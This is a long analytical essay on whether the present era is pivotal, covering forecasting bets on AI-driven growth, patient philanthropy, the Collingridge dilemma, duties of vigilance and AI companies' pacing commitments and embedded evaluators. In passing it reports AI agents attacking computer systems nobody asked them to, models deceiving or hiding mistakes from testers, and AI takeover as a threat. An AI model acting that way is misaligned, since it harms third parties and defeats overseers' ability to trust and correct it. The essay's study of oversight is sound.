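### A claim without a definition

The evidence is harder to judge because not everyone agrees on what it is evidence for. The critic who objected to Karnofsky's remark about 100,000 years also complains that he never says what would make one century more important than another. Karnofsky describes two senses of "most important century", but the critic thinks they mix the definition with the argument. It is as if someone declared 4 the most important number because it equals 2 + 2, without explaining what makes a number important.

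The critic thinks this vagueness makes the series more persuasive than it should be. Many people will agree that this "could" be the most important century, but far fewer would accept any precise version of the claim. Readers can also change what they mean by "important" to suit each post's argument. Vivid details about digital people and galaxies can make the story feel more plausible, even though each added detail makes it less likely to be true. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only about a 33% chance of being true.

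This is a fair criticism of calling this century the most important. Nobody can rank centuries without a measure of importance, so MacAskill had to invent one before he could discuss Parfit's claim. The criticism matters less for vigilance, because the civil servant doesn't need a ranking. She can ask more definite questions, such as whether AI will be able to do most office work by 2035 or whether a law would be hard to repeal. The answers will help her decide what to read and what to put in the law.

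The critic also uses the economist Philip Trammell's essay *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* to explain why believers can become too confident. Imagine that 1,000 people read a long argument with ten uncertain steps, and that a tenth of those still reading give up at each step because they find it unconvincing. By the end, about 350 people accept the whole argument and about 650 have rejected it. The 350 know that nearly everyone who finished the argument agrees with them. They also know that 90% of the people who considered any particular step accepted it, so each sceptic seems to have made an unusual mistake, even though most of the original readers became sceptics.

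Trammell concludes that believers should give some weight to widespread disagreement even when they think they can answer every individual objection. How much they can learn from people who never engaged with the argument depends on why those people didn't engage. An economist who looks at the first two steps and finds them weak provides evidence against the argument, but someone who is too busy to read it provides hardly any.

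Surveys of specialists on AI risk are affected by the same selection, because people who find the risks implausible seldom choose to work on them. Agreement among specialists is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In 2020 MacAskill noted that few outsiders had examined the arguments in depth. Measurements of what AI systems can do are valuable partly because a sceptic can check them without accepting any of the ten steps.

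### What the wagers could show

In February 2026 deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would still be basically normal on 14 February 2029. He would win only if all 17 of his conditions held. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a page on a site where people trade play money on forecasts, lists them all. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and employment in professional and business services must not have fallen by more than 35%.

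Alexander didn't accept those terms. According to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he replied that his median date for human-level AI was more like the early 2030s and that large economic effects might take a few more years. He offered to make the same bet for 2036. deBoer thought this was typical of people who make dramatic predictions and then push back the date. The two had not agreed on terms when TBPN interviewed deBoer on 18 February. His complaint is fair against executives who predict mass unemployment within a couple of years, but less fair to Alexander, whose offer fits the long delay he expects between AI gaining an ability and people using it.

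Most of the conditions are loose. Productivity could grow by 6% a year for three years, more than four times its recent average, and deBoer would still win. He commented that he found it hard to set limits that an ordinary disaster wouldn't break, since unemployment had recently reached 15% for reasons unrelated to AI.

One much tighter condition is that no "occupational category" in the official statistics loses half its jobs. It isn't clear whether this means broad groups or narrow ones such as interpreters and translators. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling warns that deBoer could lose because some tiny category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Traders in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* gave this condition only a 71% chance of holding.

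Traders put deBoer's overall chance of winning at about 61%, and Kling put it at about 60%. The limits are generous, but 17 independent conditions that each had a 97% chance of holding would all hold only 60% of the time. Kling expects many or all of deBoer's limits to fall within six or eight years, so he isn't a sceptic about AI.

A win for deBoer in 2029 would be evidence against predictions of economic upheaval within three years. It would do little to settle his dispute with Alexander, because both men thought the economy would probably still look normal by then. The significance of a loss would depend on which condition failed. If productivity soared while professional employment collapsed, that would be strong evidence of transformation. A loss would be weak evidence if only translators had lost their jobs, or if a war had caused a deep recession.

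The economist Benjamin Moll and MacAskill agreed on a better test in August 2026. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if real American output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% higher than a year earlier. At an ordinary growth rate of 2% a year, a rise of that size would take about seven years.

The 15% growth is measured from the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and then rose to 98 within a year, it would have grown by 15%, but Moll's side would not have to pay. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day count AI systems as people.

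MacAskill bet on explosive growth, staking $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and three other people made similar bets with each other at the same odds. MacAskill breaks even at these odds if the chance of such growth is 20%. His 2020 paper, by contrast, cited evidence that growth was slowing and might even turn negative by the end of the century. The odds are only a rough guide to his beliefs, because any winnings will go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, and a donation may do less good once explosive growth has begun. The bet also doesn't commit him to the hinge of history hypothesis, since an economy could grow explosively while later generations still had more influence than we do.

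A win for MacAskill would be stronger evidence than a win for Moll. Suppose the civil servant puts the chance that her period is pivotal at 10%. She thinks growth of this kind has a 30% chance of happening by 2033 if the period is pivotal and a 1% chance if it isn't. Her probability would then rise to about 77% if MacAskill won but fall only to about 7% if Moll did. The fall would be small because a pivotal change could easily arrive later or take a form that doesn't raise output. Even if MacAskill won, she still wouldn't know whether anyone could steer the change or which laws would help.

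Moll would also win if AI caused a catastrophe that wrecked the economy before 2034. Karnofsky avoided this problem in an earlier bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Karnofsky pays Caplan $1,000. Growth of 3.5% a year would only double output over those 20 years, and Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every previous 20-year period.

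Caplan, who will judge the result himself, has agreed to count production that official statistics might miss, such as factories that AI systems build in space for their own purposes. But the bet still covers only changes in output. If a government used AI to make its rule permanent while the economy grew at 3% a year, Karnofsky would still owe Caplan $1,000.

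## Should people act now, wait, or prepare?

The bets on economic growth run for years, and Parliament will vote on this year's bills before then, so the civil servant can't wait for the results to learn whether her period is pivotal. She could act now on her best guess, save her money and effort until people know more, or spend a little now on preparations she may never need.

### The case for waiting

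MacAskill's case for waiting is mainly financial. If a donor invests $1,000 and it grows by 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $17 million in 200 years. MacAskill also expects investments to grow faster than the world economy. If the gap is one percentage point a year, the fund's share of the world economy will be about seven times as large after 200 years. For a donor who cares equally about everyone in the next billion years, a delay of two centuries matters very little.

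Later donors may also know more. In MacAskill's example, someone has a 60% chance of using their resources well. Success produces one unit of good and failure produces none, so the expected result is 0.6 units. If new evidence would raise their chance of success to 80%, the expected result would be 0.8 units, and they should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to get that evidence. By the same calculation, a donor with a 60% chance should hand the money to a successor with an 80% chance, even if the transfer loses some value.

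The forum post *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* applies similar reasoning to global poverty. Shares have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over the past 125 years, while the incomes of the world's poorest have grown by about 2.6% a year over the past 35. A donor who invests the money and gives it later can therefore give more, even relative to the recipients' incomes. One reader replied that the best charities may run out of uses for extra money in the meantime. The author answered that the number of charities GiveWell had found to do much better than giving people cash had risen from three in 2015 to seven in 2018.

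In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines a donor giving $10 billion to poor people now and the recipients investing it themselves. If waiting to spend the money were better for them, they could choose to wait. This is a good objection when the recipients are alive, but it doesn't apply to people who will be born in 2200, because they can't invest money today.

### Do later people have more influence?

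MacAskill also offers an inductive argument, which reasons from a past trend to the future:

1. People's influentialness has risen over time, mainly because they have gained knowledge and opportunities.
2. Knowledge and opportunities will probably keep improving.
3. Therefore, the people to whom we could pass our resources will probably be more influential than we are.

He compares us with a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium. This person knew nothing about the danger from asteroids and couldn't have deflected one anyway. They probably also thought that slavery was natural and that heretics deserved torture, so they might have done harm with a fund for improving the world.

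1970 is a closer comparison. By then, computer scientists had warned about AI, but nobody had described nuclear winter, and philosophers had hardly begun to study population ethics, which asks how to value creating new people. MacAskill thinks our own gaps in knowledge are just as serious. For example, we don't know how large a disaster civilisation could recover from. But he doesn't conclude that people should wait for ever, because learning will eventually slow down and each generation that waits has less of the future left to influence.

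Mogensen replies that the argument depends on an unclear distinction between spending resources directly and investing them. MacAskill counts winning people over to impartial altruism as investment, but he seems to count other lasting changes in values as direct spending. A campaigner who persuades members of parliament to abolish torture is apparently spending her time, but she is investing it if she persuades them to care about all of humanity. It isn't obvious why the two should be classed differently.

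If investing instead means using resources for the sake of a distant result, then most longtermist spending is investment, including money spent today on research to prevent extinction. Longtermists would then have to invest by definition, but this would give them no reason to prefer shares to research.

Mogensen also argues that a rising trend wouldn't favour saving even if the distinction were clear. Suppose that $100 of direct spending did one unit of good in 1600 and does 100 units today, and that investing $100 did the same amount of good as spending it at each date. Influence has risen a hundredfold, but a donor today has no reason to prefer either option. MacAskill compares how much good direct spending could do at different times, but he needs to compare direct spending with investment.

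Mogensen is right about the missing comparison, though equal figures for investing and direct spending in 1600 would need some explanation. Someone who invested money then could have passed on four centuries of interest to people with today's knowledge and opportunities. Investing could have done as little good as direct spending only if the money was usually lost before it reached them, perhaps through war, theft or heirs who spent it on other things. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether the money, and the chance to use it, will survive.

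### If the decisive event comes first

Waiting to spend money fails if the decisive event happens first. A fund that has grown 17,000-fold is useless if humanity is extinct, and nearly useless if a dictator has already locked in his values. MacAskill accepts this, but he treats the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in as a separate reason to spend sooner, not as part of his measure of influentialness.

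*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* suggests subtracting the yearly risk of losing the money from its growth rate. The same method works for the risk of losing the opportunity. Suppose a fund grows by 5% a year and the opportunity to use it well has a 1% chance of closing each year. After 200 years, each dollar is still worth about $2,300 in expectation, although the opportunity has only a 13% chance of still being open. If the yearly chance is 5%, each dollar is worth about 61 cents, so the donor should have spent it at the start.

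The choice between acting now and waiting therefore depends heavily on forecasts about AI. Karnofsky's 2021 estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 works out to roughly 1.8% a year. At that rate, even someone who thought its arrival would close every opportunity could have defended waiting. Someone who now sees a 50% chance of it within ten years faces a risk of almost 7% a year, and the usual returns on investment don't make up for that.

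Some donors can save while others spend now. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models donors with different degrees of patience who fund the same public good. In the simplest cases, only the impatient donors spend early on, and only the patient ones spend later. A patient donor can therefore reasonably save if others are already paying for the urgent work, but should check that they are.

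### Early control and late knowledge

The best argument for acting now is that some opportunities last only a short time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example of the United States and China agreeing to share power and wealth no matter which of them first builds AI far more capable than people. Before either knows who will win, both may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the gains to a 20% chance of having everything, but once one country has won, it has little reason to share.

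In 1980 the British historian of science David Collingridge described a more general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, people can still steer it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know about the harms, but by then "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In 1930 a government could have stopped the small CFC industry with one regulation but had no reason to. By 1974 there was a reason, but companies around the world had built their products around CFCs.

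People who act early may do harm when they mean to help, for example by founding a new AI laboratory. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

History suggests that the dilemma is real but often manageable. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, regulators have done well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. They don't need to understand every new engine to know that its exhaust contains pollutants. The risks of nuclear power and aviation are harder to predict, but engineers can build in several layers of protection, and trained staff run the systems. In the 1970s, biologists paused their first experiments with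 recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, assessed the risks, and resumed under stricter safety rules.

Technologies have been harder to control when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm after companies were already selling the product, as with CFCs. The article also lists AI among technologies that are hard to control because they are loosely defined. A law aimed at "AI" could burden a harmless translation program and miss a dangerous system that its makers call something else. But some parts of AI are easier to control than others. Inspectors could monitor the few companies that train the most powerful models more easily than they could monitor millions of users.

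Collingridge himself favored decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. For example, a city could build one large power station or 20 small ones. The large one might produce cheaper electricity, but the city would be stuck with it if the design proved unsafe. Similarly, the civil servant could recommend one-year contracts with several AI suppliers instead of a 20-year contract with one.

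Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge didn't explain how to decide who is affected by a technology and should therefore have a say. His advice also helps less when a decision can't be divided into small steps. A company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download can't get it back if it proves dangerous.

### Preparing for a century in a decade

By 2025 MacAskill had changed his view of AI, and he and Moorhouse were arguing for preparation. They think that if AI systems did much of the research that improves them, the resulting "intelligence explosion" would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

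One thought experiment compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years to show what such rapid change might be like. The United States starts the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer a Soviet ultimatum. People still think at their normal speed, as if they had lived through the real century awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

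The forecast is based on comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold, or perhaps 10,000-fold allowing for slow experiments and equipment shortages. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade after it matches human effort. That is about a ten-million-fold rise, so their conclusion would hold even if growth were much slower.

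The argument is weakest on how well thinking can replace experiments. Even a million brilliant AI researchers would have to wait to see whether a drug harms patients after five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could make up for slower progress in other fields. That may be true of the average pace of progress, but the civil servant needs to know which technologies will arrive quickly.

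If institutions are as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people have more reason to prepare, because a parliament that takes years to pass a law against AI-designed weapons gives someone more time to build them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments that could greatly change the value of the future, depending on how people handle them:

| Challenge | Example | Why people can't leave all of it to later AI |
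|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with goals of their own disempower humanity | It could happen before anyone has trustworthy AI to prevent it |
| Destructive technologies | A small group designs a deadly virus | Weapons may arrive before defences |
| Concentration of power | A ruler replaces soldiers with machines that never disobey | Whoever seizes power may control the later AI |
| Value lock-in | A regime copies its values into AI officials | Later generations may be unable to undo it |
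| Digital minds | Companies create conscious software without legal rights | Early laws may last for a long time |
| Space | One country claims most of the useful asteroids | Treaties take years to negotiate |
| Competitive pressure | Countries skip safety tests to keep up with rivals | Rivals may bargain only while they don't know who will win |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI systems persuade people of falsehoods | Persuasive AI may arrive before good fact-checkers |

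Their list also includes challenges that nobody has thought of yet, and the opportunity to make everyone much richer.

A sceptic could say that only AI alignment matters now. If people fail to align AI, they will lose control anyway, and if they succeed, AI can solve the other problems for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some tasks can be left for AI. A chemist may spend five years searching for new medicines by hand, only for AI to then do the same work far faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that changes people's preferences, since both will probably arrive late.

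AI doesn't have to be superhuman to help a general carry out a coup. If he succeeds, he will control the more capable systems that come later, so his opponents won't be able to use them to restore democracy. A minister also can't use an AI adviser, even a perfectly aligned one, if the department hasn't approved it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several kinds of preparation. Before a crisis, developers can test AI systems that check arguments and make forecasts, and governments can approve secure versions for officials. AI companies can decide in advance what a system should do if a president gives it an order that may be unconstitutional. Governments can also agree to rules that take effect only under certain conditions, such as limits on claiming resources in space that apply once the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. To avoid arguing about whether an intelligence explosion has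 begun, they could treat it as having started when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think little would be lost by much of this preparation if the explosion never came, and they compare it to buying home insurance before there is a fire. The comparison is reasonable for training officials or agreeing on a definition. It is less convincing for their suggestion that speeding up AI research now could make the later explosion slower and easier to manage. If they are wrong, the policy only brings the danger closer. People should judge such a proposal as they would any other early action, even if it is called preparation.

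### When each policy wins

Suppose the civil servant has to choose rules for a new AI system. As in MacAskill's example, she has a 60% chance of choosing well now and an 80% chance if she waits a year, and a good choice is worth one unit. If she waits, there is a 30% chance that she will be too late, because the government may sign contracts that it can't easily cancel. For 0.05 units, she could train inspectors and draft several versions of the rules while she gathers evidence. She could then move faster, which would reduce the chance of being too late to 10%. These additional numbers are invented.

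| Policy | Expected value if a bad choice achieves nothing | Expected value if a bad choice does one unit of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Wait a year | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Prepare, then act | 0.67 | 0.49 |

If she waits, for example, she has a 70% chance of being in time and an 80% chance of then choosing well, which gives 0.56. If bad choices do harm, her 20% chance of making one reduces this to 0.42. The possibility of harm is therefore enough to make waiting better than acting now.

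Preparing is best in both columns because it requires giving up little and lets her use what she learns. If she had to give up more than 0.12 units to prepare, she would do better to act now where mistakes are harmless and to wait where they are harmful. Waiting is also best if there is no danger of being too late, since she would get the full benefit of learning without giving up anything to prepare.

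If the vote is tonight, she has no time to wait or prepare. She should act on her 60% chance of being right even if a mistake would do harm, because the expected result is still positive. If that chance were below 50%, she should leave the rules alone.

She doesn't have to treat every part of a bill the same way. If one clause would give a company permanent control of a public service, she can propose an end date now, because the government can renew the contract if the company does well. Rules for molecular factories can wait until someone is close to building one.

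## What would the duty require, and of whom?

The civil servant can prepare for this year's bills because she knows roughly what she will have to decide. Most people have no such decision to prepare for, so someone who resolves to "stay vigilant" may not know what to do differently.

Karnofsky suggested that people learn about AI, science and technology in general, and the relevant areas of policy and national security. They could also move their careers in a more relevant direction when they saw an opportunity, and take any robustly good action they found. He suggested getting to know others with the same concerns, which he believed had been one of the biggest reasons people came to do valuable work.

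### Which actions are robust?

To check whether an action is robust, a person can list the main views of what is coming and ask what the action would do if each were true. The action should help under most of them and do no serious harm under the others, since a small benefit in four cases wouldn't make up for a war in the fifth.

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky lists research into how AI systems reason as clearly valuable, but says that helping one country get ahead in AI could make matters better or worse.

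| If it turns out that... | Research into how AI systems reason | Helping one country get ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | Helps people spot dangerous systems | Speeds up a race to build them |
| Alignment is easy and the country is well governed | Gives people grounds to worry less | Puts power in better hands |
| Alignment is easy and the country is badly governed | Gives people grounds to worry less | Helps a bad government entrench itself |

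Karnofsky's alternative is to help the country's government become more thoughtful and inclusive, which is good whether or not the country ends up in the lead.

An action can pass this test and still have effects that nobody listed. In 2021, Karnofsky also gave the example of training AI systems with human feedback to write better summaries. OpenAI used much the same method to build ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. The research may still have been worthwhile, but it made AI easier to sell as well as to steer. People therefore have to repeat the test as they learn more.

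Experts still disagree about some of the most important actions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that companies should pause their AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Campaigning for a pause now may be right, but it isn't robust to this disagreement.

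Creating the means to slow down comes closer. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research. Someone can want governments to have those tools without thinking they should use them yet. Even this has risks, and one signatory warned that a bad version could make things worse.

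### A duty that someone could break

It is hard to break a promise to "get fit", because nobody can say when it has failed, but it is easy to break a promise to swim every Tuesday. To turn vigilance into something equally definite, a person has to settle five things in advance:

1. what to watch
2. how often to review it
3. what finding would make them act
4. what finding would let them relax
5. how much effort is enough

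Choosing the findings in advance matters because people can explain away almost anything afterwards. Someone who says in 2026 that she would worry if AI did half the work of AI research will find that harder to dismiss if it happens.

A trigger also has to leave enough time for the response. If a parliament takes 18 months to pass a law, a sign that appears 12 months before the danger comes too late, however reliable it is.

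Warnings can arrive suddenly. In early November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI itself. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. The forecaster who expected it soonest had previously given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. All of them now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

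Someone who reviewed the subject every January would have learned this two months late. But Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, so an outsider would have been wrong to do anything drastic that week. One trigger for looking harder and a more demanding one for drastic action would therefore be useful. As an example of the more demanding kind, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, recommends lobbying Congress or the Trump administration for a pause, or something close to it, if an incident about ten times as severe as the one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, happens within six months. In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

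People also need to know what evidence would justify relaxing, or their vigilance can only increase. That evidence has to be more likely if the danger is small than if it is large. A quiet year isn't enough, because one might also come just before a dangerous technology matured. But it would be reassuring if AI research returned to its old pace for two years while companies were still trying to speed it up.

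The table applies the five parts to three people. The details are proposals, and someone in a different hospital, parliament or company would need to adjust them.

| | Nurse with no link to AI | Legislator | Researcher at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches | New systems on her ward and what candidates say about AI | Independent evaluators' reports and serious incidents | How her models behave in training and tests |
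| Reviews it | Once a year and before elections | Every three months | During every major training run |
| Acts if | Her ward starts using AI, or an election could change AI policy | An evaluator reports that AI does half the work of AI research, or that a company has broken a safety promise | A model deceives its testers, or a team skips a required test |
| Relaxes if | Two yearly reviews turn up nothing she can act on | AI research stays near its old pace for two years | Tests able to find the fault repeatedly find nothing |
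| Has done enough after | About four hours a year | A day a month, with help from a well-informed adviser | The tests are complete and someone has dealt with the results |

The nurse is mostly watching for a change in her own position. If her hospital buys a system that recommends doses of medicine, she has a link to AI through her work, and she should learn how the system fails and report any dose that looks wrong. Until then, her main influence on AI is her vote. If she finds no such change for two years, she can drop the yearly review and read about AI only before elections.

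The legislator's main problem is speed. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The legislator can't make parliament fast, but she can hold hearings, agree definitions and draft a bill before the evaluator's report arrives, so that she then only needs to introduce the bill.

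The researcher may see a warning before anyone outside her company. If a model hides a mistake from its testers, she should record the incident and tell the people responsible for safety and any outside evaluators with access. If they do nothing, she should refuse to keep developing that model. Jurkovic also advises people in the researcher's position to give outside evaluators as much access and staff time as they need.

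### Is it one duty or several?

Kant distinguished perfect duties, such as keeping a promise, from imperfect ones, such as helping others. Someone with an imperfect duty has to take the goal seriously but has some freedom to choose how, when and how much. For example, a person who gives to a cancer charity doesn't wrong a homeless shelter by not giving to it too.

The nurse's duty is imperfect. She need not read about AI on any particular evening, and she might reasonably follow pandemics or nuclear weapons instead. Four hours a year is therefore a sensible amount for her rather than a quota. She would fail in her duty only if she never thought about any of the dangers she could help her society avoid.

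The legislator and the researcher have much less freedom because their duties come with their jobs. A lifeguard, unlike other swimmers, has to watch the pool, and helping at a food bank would not excuse her for leaving it. Voters have asked the legislator to look after laws they have no time to read, so they can fairly complain if she votes on an AI bill without understanding it. The researcher has a stricter form of Jonas's duty to know because she can see the danger and also helps to create it.

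Some of the most important actions are beyond any individual. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by industry employees, points out that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. A researcher can't have a duty to slow the whole industry, because she has no way of doing it. If anyone has that duty, companies and governments share it, and they can fulfil it only through institutions such as inspectorates and treaties.

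A philosopher might object that an unorganised group can't make decisions and so can't have duties. But its members can have a duty to organise. Suppose a swimmer is trapped under a boat on a beach, and lifting the boat takes five people. None of the five strangers nearby has a duty to lift it alone, but each ought to call the others over and help lift if they come. Signing the statement was like calling the others over, and someone still has to do the work.

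The nurse can spend so little time on AI only because other people watch it for her. She doesn't test her own drinking water either. If she learned that nobody was testing it, she would have good reason to demand that the government appoint someone, but she wouldn't have to test it herself. Her share of the collective duty is similar, and she can do much of it by voting for people who will set up and fund competent institutions.

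### Does the duty demand too much?

If the whole future may be at stake, four hours a year can look absurdly little. A critic could argue that the duty would therefore require the nurse to give up her evenings, then her savings and finally her job, and that a duty requiring this much must be mistaken.

As with the civil servant's two hours a week, high stakes don't justify unlimited effort. The nurse's first few hours of reading might change her vote, but her five-hundredth probably won't change anything. She would also have to take the time from something else, and patients need her. British nurses must complete 35 hours of professional training every three years to stay on the register, or about 12 hours a year, so four hours is about a third of their yearly requirement.

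Karnofsky's own career advice is moderate. On Cold Takes he wrote that it is bad to rush into an AI-related job that is a mediocre fit, and better to build skills elsewhere while waiting for a great fit. He also thought a fanatical "time to be a hero" attitude could do harm, and preferred that people work at a sustainable pace and look after their mental health.

The philosopher Liam Murphy defended another limit in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He argued that when a group shares a duty to do good, nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. On this view, the nurse doesn't have to read for forty hours to make up for nine colleagues who read nothing.

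The same argument helps the legislator much less. If one of two lifeguards falls asleep, the other has to watch the whole pool and can't say that half of it was her fair share. Similarly, a legislator whose colleagues ignore AI has more work to do, at least until she can persuade some of them to join her.

For the researcher, the duty may be very demanding. If she refuses to keep working on a deceptive model, she could lose her job. But a structural engineer who finds a crack in a bridge has to report it even if she loses the contract, and few people think this is too much to require of engineers. The researcher chose her work, earns a good living from it and exposes other people to its risks. The objection that the duty is too demanding succeeds against a version that would require the same sacrifice from the nurse.

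### Promises that depend on what AI can do

Publishing a safety policy, inviting inspectors in and postponing a model count as vigilance only if they help someone notice a danger and the company would then act differently. Otherwise they show at most that the company wants to be careful, or to look careful.

Some companies and policy experts favour "if-then commitments", a term Karnofsky has helped to popularise. A company promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, and to delay the model if necessary. For example, it might promise not to release a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon until it can reliably block requests for such help. Such a commitment covers the trigger and the condition for relaxing, provided that someone tests for the ability often enough.

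One promise in Amodei's essay is much vaguer. He believes AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not say what finding would make Anthropic stop, so nobody outside the company could tell when it should have stopped. The promise may be sincere, but by itself it is only a sign of vigilance.

Anthropic's new waiting period is far more definite. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of AI capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Outsiders with enough access could check whether the company had kept this promise. But the period ends after a fixed time, not when testing reaches a particular result. Two weeks of testing are valuable if the testers can extend the wait when they discover something alarming, but otherwise the wait only postpones the model's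 use in that research.

The delay would also be short. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 60-day version that Amodei suggests for legislation would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two".

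In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day rule to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He thinks the driver should stop. Amodei could answer that other drivers would keep going. Still, trying the rule is useful practice, as Lifland acknowledges, because a company that has never held back a model for two weeks may find it hard to do so for three months.

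Another problem is who decides. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has a strong financial reason to conclude that its models are safe enough.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator has less reason to reach that conclusion, but companies often used to give outsiders only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why testing at that stage could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it,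 and the risks also depend on how well the company monitors what the model does.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six people from METR roughly the access its own risk assessors have. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. Without this last condition, readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic was misusing its power to make cuts.

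OpenAI followed in November with more limited arrangements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

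Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to accept them. But he says the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Safety researchers who spoke to NPR made the same complaint. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. That makes it harder to mistake a narrow inspection for a full one, though it doesn't give the evaluators more access.

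Evaluators also need an income. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture's evaluators may be scrupulous, but a firm that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient.

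Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners, however, work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only investigate, publish and embarrass the company. The evaluators do the watching that vigilance requires, and at Anthropic they seem well placed to do it. The company, its customers or a legislator with a bill ready must then act on what they find.

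### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that its alignment and security were not yet good enough for the next generation of models, and it wanted to improve both, including the protection of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model.

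Lifland estimates from his modelling that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. That is about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed the training run but didn't stop its research, so its staff can keep finding better methods and use them when the run begins.

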